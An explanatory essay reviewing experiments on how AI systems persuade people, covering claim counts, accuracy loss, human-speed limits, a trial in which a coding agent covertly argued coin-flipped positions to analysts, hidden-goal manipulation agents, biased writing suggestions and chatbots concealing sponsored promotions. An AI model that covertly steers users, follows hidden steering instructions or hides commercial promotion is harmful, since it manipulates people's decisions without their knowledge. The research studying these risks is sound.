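Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message written by GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

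Conversation was clearly more persuasive, but a single message still had about two-thirds of the effect of a discussion that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. When the researchers asked people again a month later, the estimated effects were nearly equal, at 3.2 points for the GPT-4o conversation and 3.0 for the message. The confidence interval for the message runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so conversation may have kept a modest advantage. The immediate difference matters for a saver about to press "continue", but one message might do about as well as a conversation for a voter with a month to go.

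This comparison can't show why conversation works better. A conversation contains more text than a 200-word message, but the model also answers the person's own objections, and the person has to type out their views. To separate the effect of the amount of text from these other differences, the researchers looked at what the models wrote.

### Claims and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, argue like a professional debater, or show that other people agreed ("norms"). "Moral reframing" meant appealing to the person's own values, and "deep canvassing" meant asking about the person's views and listening before arguing. A mixed instruction let the model choose among the strategies. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable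 claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The table shows the third experiment. The message counts are averages calculated from the published totals.

| Instruction | AI messages per conversation | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with basic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 6.4 | 21.8 | +2.8 points |
| Mixed | 7.0 | 12.4 | +1.9 |
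| Debate | 6.0 | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6.6 | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | 6.7 | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | 7.0 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 7.7 | 2.4 | −3.5 |

The instruction that produced the most claims was the most persuasive, and the two that produced the fewest were the least persuasive. Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

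The number of messages shows no such pattern. Deep canvassing led to the longest exchanges and had the smallest effect. If quantity matters, it seems to be the amount of information rather than the number of messages.

Even the link with information has exceptions. With the norms instruction, the model made nearly three times as many claims as with the basic one but was slightly less persuasive. It made about as many claims as with the debate instruction but was two points less persuasive, so the kind of claim must matter too. The information instruction also told the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know and deal with common misconceptions. An AI that does this will make more claims, and probably better ones. The experimenters randomised the instruction, not the number of claims, so the 0.30 points can't be read as the effect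 of adding one more claim.

Conversations with very few claims were also persuasive. Averaged over the experiments, the basic instruction had an effect of 8.3 points and the information instruction 10.6. Deep canvassing came 1.5 points below basic, so conversations with only one or two claims had an effect of about 6.8 points, nearly two-thirds of that of the information instruction. Information therefore accounts for a good deal of the difference between a strong strategy and a weak one, but much of the effect occurred with little of it. The deep canvassing conversations still involved plenty of messages, so they are not examples of a small footprint.

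### Better replies and personal details

One result from the same experiments fits the quantity view badly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation in progress and predict how far the person's attitude would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about a seventh of the gain. The conversations didn't get longer either; the larger Llama model sent an average of 6.1 messages with selection and 6.4 without.

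Most of the improvement seems to have come from choosing better replies. The technique helped commercial models less, adding about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. The results still show that an AI can become more persuasive without sending more messages or many more facts.

In these experiments, knowing about the person added just 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. That gives little support to the idea that personalisation lets an assistant say less, for example by making only one remark, about retirement, to a saver who worries about retiring late. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial rating and written reasons, and training models on conversations that included nine further details, such as age, ideology and party. No method added more than a point. This is good evidence against large gains from such information on political issues.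 It is weaker evidence about an assistant that has months of a user's private messages, which would know much more about the user.

### The loss of accuracy

As the models made more claims, the claims became less accurate. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

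Falsehoods don't appear to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 points worse, within the range of chance). Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved attitudes by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate.

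The people in the conversations were much worse at spotting inaccurate claims. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

### Holding the AI to human speed

The later experiments come closer to directly varying how much is said. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people and compared AI systems with human persuaders, including ordinary participants, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. They could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points and professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations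 in their careers, by 5.9 points.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind.

At the same time, the researchers tested the version of the AI restricted to human message length and speed. The debaters in the first study had written about 50 words per message and spent about 90 seconds on each. To imitate them, the software delayed each AI reply by a random time averaging 92 seconds and gave the model a target message length.

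The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers corrected it every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, the new target was

target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if the goal were 51 words and the AI had averaged 61 by the halfway point, its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words. This matches the AI's average message length to the debaters', though individual messages may differ. The restricted AI averaged 55 words per message.

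| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 |

The AI tied with the coached debaters when it had to write as little and as slowly as they did, losing the four-point lead it had without those limits. With more than 1,000 conversations on each side, the comparison could still have missed a difference of a point or so. This is the strongest single result for the view that quantity matters, because people were randomly assigned to the restricted or the unrestricted AI.

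The result also puts a limit on how much quantity matters. The unrestricted AI had an average effect of 13.9 points across the two studies, so the restricted version must have kept roughly 70% of it. It did so with a fifth of the words per message and a third of the claims (about 12 per conversation instead of 37). If all of the restricted AI's effect came from its claims, the first 12 added about 0.8 points each and the next 25 about 0.17 each. The effect of additional claims shrinks considerably even in the data most favourable to the quantity view.

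The experiment varied the length of the messages but barely varied their number. It shows that six short messages persuade less than six long ones, but not that three long messages persuade less than six.

The experiment also doesn't separate length from speed, because the restriction changed both. Testing an AI that replied instantly in 55 words, and another that took a minute and a half to send 294, would have shown which mattered. Waiting 92 seconds for each of six replies adds about nine minutes, and some people may have lost interest. Participants' ratings suggest that loss of interest isn't the full explanation. With the restricted AI, their ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100, while enjoyment fell by 6.4 and feeling understood by 6.8.

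### Why more claims might persuade more

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship also held among the humans alone. When the researchers included the number of claims and the number of words in the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear remaining difference between humans and AI.

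The analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. Extending this curve down to a single claim would give an effect close to zero. But the 2025 experiments, which used different models and issues, found an effect of nearly 7 points in conversations with one or two claims. The evidence supports the curve for the number of claims typical of conversations between people and AI systems, but the curve is a bad guide to the effect of a single remark.

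Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the relationship and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A larger number of claims might impress people regardless of content, as a sign that the case is strong. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.

If claims add up, or if people respond to the number of claims, an AI has to say a lot to change a decision. If one item persuades and the others have little effect, an AI that could guess the right item would need only that one. For example, a saver might ignore nine facts about the technology fund but change their mind on hearing that its fee had been halved. The small benefit of personalisation suggests that the models of 2025 couldn't guess the right item from a short profile, though such an item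 may still exist.

### Real donations

The final experiment in the 2026 set tested whether the AI's advantage extended to raising money. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

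Whether a person gives anything is a yes-or-no outcome, so the AI's lead of 6.0 percentage points over the canvassers means one extra donor for every 17 people who talked to the AI instead of a canvasser. The confidence interval runs from about 11 people to 38.

This experiment provides little evidence about quantity because it did not include a restricted AI. The researchers also instructed the model to explain what each donation would achieve, not just to supply facts. That difference matters because general information did poorly at getting signatures in the petition experiments. The evidence that more information persuades more is much stronger for opinions than for actions. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, when people received another £1 and chose again, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

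### The number of messages

Neither set of experiments randomised the number of messages. Participants could leave after two turns and had to stop at ten. Comparing short and long conversations would therefore be misleading, because people who are starting to agree with an argument may stay longer, and so may people who enjoy resisting it. The researchers also measured attitudes only before and after the conversation, not after each message.

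*Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of more than 30,000 conversational turns, criticises existing work for treating attitude change as a single end-point, and measures persuasion session by session instead. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) goes further by having people report their beliefs repeatedly during a dialogue. Some groups had exactly four turns, and others had two to ten.

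*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) comes closest to a dose-response curve. People took part in a persuasive dialogue alongside a second AI, which in some versions gave in to the persuader, and rated how far they accepted the argument after each of five turns. In some comparisons, acceptance rose after the first turn but did not change significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. In others, acceptance was clearly higher than in the first two turns only at the last turn, and much of the change came when the second AI gave in. The first pattern is consistent with a flattening curve, but an experiment can easily miss a small gain between turns, and asking people to rate themselves five times may affect their answers.

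### Six turns against one message

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did randomly assign people to one message or several, and found no clear benefit from several. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and one about whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

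- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it introduced no arguments of its own and asked questions to help people talk themselves round.

People in the conversations had to complete exactly six turns, so they couldn't choose how long to talk. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect on attitudes. The researchers had expected the generic message to be the weakest and the other three methods to be progressively stronger.

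At face value, this contradicts the 2025 result that conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. Their single messages had effects of around 3 points, so an advantage of 41% to 52% would be 1.2 to 1.6 points. Their study could therefore have missed an advantage of the same relative size, though not one of the same absolute size, which would be 3 points or more.

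The outcome measures may explain why all the effects were smaller in Argyle and colleagues' study. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the exact policy the AI had argued for. Argyle and colleagues averaged three related questions, which for immigration covered border spending, the number of immigrants and visa rules for businesses. An argument that changed someone's mind about visas might leave their other two answers unchanged, and the average would then move by only a third as much. Argyle and colleagues' participants also all started neutral or opposed to what they heard, on two issues that Americans argue about constantly. Many of the 707 British issues in the Hackenburg study were more obscure, so a new fact could make more of a difference.

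The conversations may also have added little new information. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the core argument each participant received, and the summaries were much the same for single messages and direct conversations. They intended this, because they wanted to test interaction without changing the content. If six turns mostly elaborate on one argument, the version of the quantity view that counts claims predicts little benefit from them. The two sets of results are compatible if extra messages help only when they add information. Nobody has shown this directly, since Argyle and colleagues didn't report the number of claims and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't fix the number of turns.

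Differences between models could also matter. GPT-4 was more than a year old when Argyle and colleagues used it, and some later models were noticeably more persuasive. The number of turns is a less likely explanation, because six is close to the average of seven in the 2025 experiments.

### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The conversations were about a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words in the first experiment and 757 in the second. The main outcome was whether people took the chatbot's side at all, so the effects can be converted into people per changed choice, though the "choice" here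 is a stated opinion.

| Issue and method | Risk difference | People per changed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition fees: chatbots | 20.3 points | 4.9 |
| Tuition fees: campaign video | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| Minimum wage: chatbots | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| Minimum wage: campaign video | 5.9 | 17 |

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The minimum-wage video didn't play because of a technical fault, so that row uses the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The comparison fits the quantity view, since the longer treatment had a larger effect on both issues. But a chatbot differs from a video in many ways besides length, and the short video still had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect on views about tuition fees.

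Chen and colleagues also repeated the test of the information instruction, using the same wording as Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025. It gave no overall advantage. In the first experiment, the effect on tuition fees was 19.6 points with the instruction and 21.0 without it, and the effect on the minimum wage was 13.9 with it and 13.3 without. The results differed greatly between models. In the second experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 therefore needed about 5 people per changed choice without the instruction and about 9 with it. The estimates for GPT-5 are fairly imprecise, but the older GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop, from 17.1 points to 12.7.

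This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more information persuades more. Perhaps these models supply plenty of facts without being told to, so the instruction mainly leaves less room for other things that persuade. The two issues are also familiar, so a statistic about them is less likely to be new. Chen and colleagues rated how heavily each conversation relied on sources and numbers but didn't count claims, so the instruction may not have produced many more of them.

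To look for other explanations, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score 4,790 conversations on ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that relied more on explicit sources and numbers did not change attitudes more. Attitude change was most strongly associated with calls to action, which can be as short as a sentence suggesting that the person sign a petition or contact a representative. GPT-5 used these heavily when it wasn't instructed to rely on information. However, the scores can't establish that calls to action caused the change, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to somebody who already seems to agree.

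## The view that one suggestion at the right moment is enough

On another view, a suggestion's influence depends on when it arrives. People have no firm opinion about many of their decisions, and when they have to choose, they often take a reasonable suggestion if one is in front of them. The savings app's assistant could then recommend the technology fund in one line just as the saver was about to choose, instead of sending ten messages about past returns. If this is right, testers have a harder job than on the quantity view, because a single sensible-looking sentence could have changed the decision.

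The strongest evidence for this view comes from a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the paper in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial tested the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code).

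### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The participants were 50 analysts who had passed a test in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what a programme caused. Each spent about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative, which had offered its members a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of the farms had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or discontinue it, and would extend it only if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not said how to measure productivity.

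The analysts used Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to make four analytical decisions on the way to a recommendation, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip for each analyst and decision set the agent's lean, the option it would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and argue for it as strongly as the data allowed. The agent could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted the lean.

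Turner (2026) sets out the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the rate of agreement for each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Went with the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count big producers for more | 90% |
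| Comparison method | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only farms that enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

Overall, the analysts went with the lean 86% of the time. A coin flip determined the lean, so they would have matched it about half the time if the agent had no influence.

In 38 cases, analysts had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. They switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 percentage points. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using the agent. The agent wrote the code and then recommended the opposite option on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted in a single line.

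With only 38 cases, the true effect on people who had taken a side could easily be 20 points larger or smaller than 53, but it is unlikely to be zero (p < 0.001). The result shows that the agent swayed analysts who already had an opinion, not just those who had none.

### What the 72 points compare

The main result of the trial is a gap of 72 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 60 to 83. It is the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent leaned towards it, minus the share who chose the same option when the agent leaned the other way, averaged over the four decisions. With two options and a fair coin, the gap follows almost directly from the rate of agreement a:

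gap = 2a − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

If nobody deliberately picks the opposite of what the agent favours, then in 72 of 100 decisions the analyst follows the coin, whichever way it lands. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and matches the agent's lean by luck in about 14, which brings the total to the 86 agreements.

The 72 points are the difference between a push one way and a push the other way. There was no group without a push, so this is not a risk difference in the sense used so far. The effect of a single push compared with none depends on what the analysts would have chosen without one. Suppose 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% when the agent opposes it. If 50% would have chosen it without a push, each push shifts the share by 36 points, or one changed choice for every 2.8 people. If 80% would have chosen it without a push,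 a push in its favour adds only 6 points, and a push against it removes 66.

An even split is only a guess at the baseline, though a fair one because the options were chosen to be equally defensible. Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent, but they are too few to estimate the baseline from their choices. According to 新智元, they had also chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the other 50 in other ways.

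Even 36 points is a large effect, well above the 14 to 20 points by which chatbots moved political opinions in the tests by Chen and colleagues. But few of the analysts probably had long-held views about yield per hectare, as people do about politics. The trial is therefore good evidence about decisions on which people have no settled view, but much weaker evidence when they do.

### How much the agent had to say

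The trial's 86% figure is weaker evidence for this view than it appears, because the agent argued for its lean rather than making a single suggestion per decision. Over an hour of shared work, it could mention its lean, defend it, write code that assumed it and return to it when the results came in. Herdağdelen and colleagues randomised the direction of the lean but not the number of messages in its favour. The 72 points therefore measure the effect of everything the agent did for one side and cannot be attributed to a single suggestion.

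A short push often seems to have been enough. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German report on the trial, notes that on 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. In those cases the agent had no objection to answer, so a long argument would probably have added little.

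Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The first number or proposal in a discussion tends to pull later judgments towards it. People adjust the proposal and argue over details, but few start over. Herdağdelen and colleagues say that many of their analysts probably had no opinion when the agent spoke, so they put up little resistance to the anchor.

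A single number can shift professionals' judgments without any argument. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of undergraduates. However, a valuation can shift a little without changing any decision.

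A better test of the agent would compare three versions of it. The first would say in one sentence which option it favours and then drop the subject, the second would argue as the agent did in the trial, and the third would set out both options without favouring either. The difference in people's decisions between the first and third versions would be the effect of one suggestion. The quantity view predicts that arguing would shift decisions much further than one suggestion does, while the timing view predicts that it would shift them only slightly further.

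### From four small choices to one large one

The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards rolling the service out, 54% of the analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it leaned towards discontinuing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with p = 0.069, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

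The agent may still have had influence at this stage. A coin flip splits 50 people into groups of about 25. By the formula in the section on measures, a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more on a single yes-or-no choice. An effect of 17 points would be important to the cooperative, but the trial was too small to confirm or exclude it. The four analytical decisions gave a much clearer answer because each analyst made all four, which provided about 200 decisions instead of 50.

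When the analysts reached the recommendation, they had less room for judgment because they also had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, and the agent had already helped to produce that estimate. Each analytical choice could shift the estimated productivity gain by several percentage points. With a threshold of 3% to 4%, the four earlier choices therefore largely determined whether the estimate fell above or below it.

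Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this by predicting the recommendations from the four coin flips alone. They correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with the 61% they would have got by always guessing the more common answer. The 82% excludes analysts who recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial. The researchers had not planned this analysis. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, so only about three analysts shared each one, and a rule based on so few people can look more accurate than it would be on a new group. But the result is what one would expect if people follow the lean 86% of the time and the choices determine the estimate.

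The trial's most useful finding for the study of small interventions is that the agent influenced the recommendation most through earlier remarks about hectares and weighting, which had no obvious connection with closing a service. Somebody looking for that influence would look at what the agent said about the recommendation itself, where its effect was weakest. In the savings app, the equivalent would be an assistant that never recommends a fund but suggests judging funds by their best five years.

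The agent might also have led analysts to recommend something their own estimates did not support. The trial estimated this effect at 23 points, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.110).

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

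More than half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the agent's views had been assigned. Analysts who had followed every lean rated their confidence in their recommendation at 71 on average, on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake a professional reputation on it). Those who had departed from the lean at least once averaged 73, so confidence did not indicate how far an analyst had followed the agent.

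The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because the questions asked for the reasons behind a choice, and "the agent suggested it" is not much of a reason. Someone who repeats a colleague's good argument without naming the colleague may still remember where it came from. A direct question about the agent's role in each decision might have led more people to acknowledge it. The estate agents are a clearer example of people being wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter reports that the students admitted the listed price had affected them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

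Even so, the written explanations would mislead anyone who relied on them. A manager would find sound reasons in the analyst's own voice and could not know that, if the coin had landed the other way, the analyst would probably have written equally sound reasons for the other option. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

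### Limits of the trial

The sample of 50 people is large enough to establish that the effect on the analytical decisions is large, since even the bottom of the interval is 60 points, but too small to show who is more susceptible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of experience. The group was also less senior than some headlines implied. Although 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.

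Researchers register their plans in advance so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the best result. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens this protection. Flexible analysis is unlikely to have produced the 72-point gap, however, because the gap is a simple count of who chose what. Late registration is a bigger worry for the borderline results, where a different statistical model could move a p-value across 0.05.

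The researchers point out that the trial used one task with synthetic data, that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and that they had told the agent to take a side. An agronomist might have had firm views on yield per hectare. The instruction to take a side limits what the trial shows about ordinary use but not about deliberate influence, since an operator with a favourite option could write the same hidden instruction.

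An agent with no assigned lean still favors some options. When the researchers ran the agent this way, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so the coin flips probably replaced leans it would otherwise have had.

### Altered explanations

Other experiments have used smaller changes than an hour with an argumentative agent. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin kept an AI's advice the same and changed only the explanation that came with it. Such explanations typically highlight the facts that most influenced the AI's prediction. If the task is to judge from a profile whether a defendant will reoffend, the explanation might highlight the number of previous convictions.

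Li and Yin collected data on how people combine an AI's recommendation and its explanation into a decision. They trained a model to predict that decision, then used the model to find explanations that should move people towards a target option. In experiments on several tasks, the altered explanations did move people towards the target, whether the researchers aimed at better decisions or worse ones. People often noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

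The intervention changes only one explanation per decision and leaves the facts and advice the same, but the method depends on a search guided by data on earlier participants. The target option need not be the one the AI openly recommends, so a tester who checked only the recommendations would find nothing wrong with them.

In an experiment published in 2026, Shutong Fan and colleagues had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers and asked 205 participants how far they trusted the output. People trusted wrong answers with these explanations nearly as much as correct answers with ordinary ones. The experiment measured only trust, so it does not show how many people would have acted on the wrong answers. It suggests that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that advice is right, at least for people who can't check the answer themselves.

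### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

If one well-placed suggestion is enough, elaborate psychological techniques should add little. Sahand Sabour and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Participants talked to one of three AI agents about financial decisions, such as which product to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. The first agent tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering participants towards an option that was worse for them. The third had the same goal and a set of explicit psychological tactics to use.

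The table shows how often people moved towards the harmful option.

| Type of decision | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal alone produced a risk difference of 26.5 percentage points for financial decisions and 29.5 for emotional ones, or about one changed preference for every three or four people. Adding the tactics did not increase either figure. Unlike the coin-flip trial, this one had a comparison group that nobody was trying to steer, and its target option was bad for the participants.

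The trial is not a clean test of the timing view, because people had whole conversations with the agents. It also can't show that tactics are useless, because with 233 people divided among three agents, it could have missed an advantage of 10 points or more. The agent with only a hidden goal could also choose its own methods, and a capable language model may use flattery or urgency without being given a list. The result does suggest that removing the list would not make such an agent much safer, which is a concern for pre-release tests that mainly look for listed tactics.

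### Suggestions that arrive while people write

Writing assistants allow a more direct test of timing because they make suggestions while a person is forming a sentence. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggested continuations favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side.

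Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since run two larger preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people in all, on other social issues. People's attitudes again moved towards the side the assistant favoured. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

In this work, suggestions had a larger effect when they appeared while people were writing than when people read similar suggestions as a fixed piece of text. The content was much the same, so the amount of information can't explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that how and when a suggestion arrives matters, apart from what it contains.

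A suggested phrase may shift attitudes because the person who accepts it puts the argument into their own text, rather than because of its timing. People tend to bring their attitudes into line with what they have written. The analysts who repeated the agent's arguments as their own may have gone through something similar. The intervention was also more than a single suggestion, since an assistant can offer a new phrase every few words, and the outcome was an attitude rather than an action.

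### Sponsored recommendations

Shopping involves an actual choice, and companies have a reason to influence it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people used either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The search engine gave those books better placement, and the chatbot had instructions to promote them.

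People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, while those who talked to the persuasive chatbot did so 61.2% of the time. Books were marked as sponsored at random, regardless of quality, so without any steering people should have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Better placement therefore had almost no effect, while the chatbot added about 41 percentage points, or one changed choice for every two or three people. The coin-flip trial has no such baseline for what people choose without a push.

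Labelling the promoted books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect. When the chatbot had instructions to conceal the promotion, fewer than one person in ten detected it.

The weak effect of placement is a problem for a simple version of the timing view, because a book near the top of the search results is also a suggestion at the moment of choice, and hardly anyone took it. The chatbot could respond to what each person wanted and say why a particular book would suit them. So one suggestion may be enough only if it comes with a reason, or from something that appears to have understood the request. The stakes were also low, since the books were free and any of them might have been a good read. People may be more careful when the decision involves £1,000.

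### Whether following the agent is a mistake

The best objection is that people do follow suggestions, but there is nothing wrong with doing so. An analyst with an hour cannot investigate every choice. If two options are both defensible, and a competent adviser prefers one and gives honest reasons, accepting the advice saves time and risks little. People treat advice from good colleagues the same way.

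The coin-flip trial gives this objection some support. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent (6%) made serious errors of method or coding, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The analysts were not randomly assigned to work with or without the agent, so its help may not explain the whole difference. Still, an analyst who has watched the agent write correct code all morning has reason to trust its opinion on weighting.

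That trust can be misplaced even when the adviser is usually good. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who examined images with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were worse at finding difficult cancers with it. Six readers is a very small sample, but the case shows why skilled readers needed to know whether the system was better than they were on the hard images, not just how well it did overall.

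The more direct reply is that the agent's lean in the trial carried no information. A coin chose it, so

P(option A is better | the agent favours A) = P(option A is better)

An analyst who knew this would have given the agent's preference no weight. The agent's arguments were honest, and an analyst could still learn something from them, but the agent would have argued just as sincerely for the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. In roughly seven out of ten decisions, the analysts accepted whichever case they heard, so those arguments can't have been what distinguished the better option from the worse one.

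This reply shows that even sensible deference gives control of the decision to whoever sets the lean. The analysts had no reason to suspect a coin, and given what they knew, following the agent may well have been sensible. But they would have behaved the same way if an operator with a stake in the advisory service had written the instructions.

Each option was defensible, but the choice between them still affected the result. A different weighting could move the estimate by several percentage points, and together the four choices could decide whether farmers kept the service. An analyst might reasonably defer on each close call and still sign a recommendation that mostly reflected four choices that could have gone either way.

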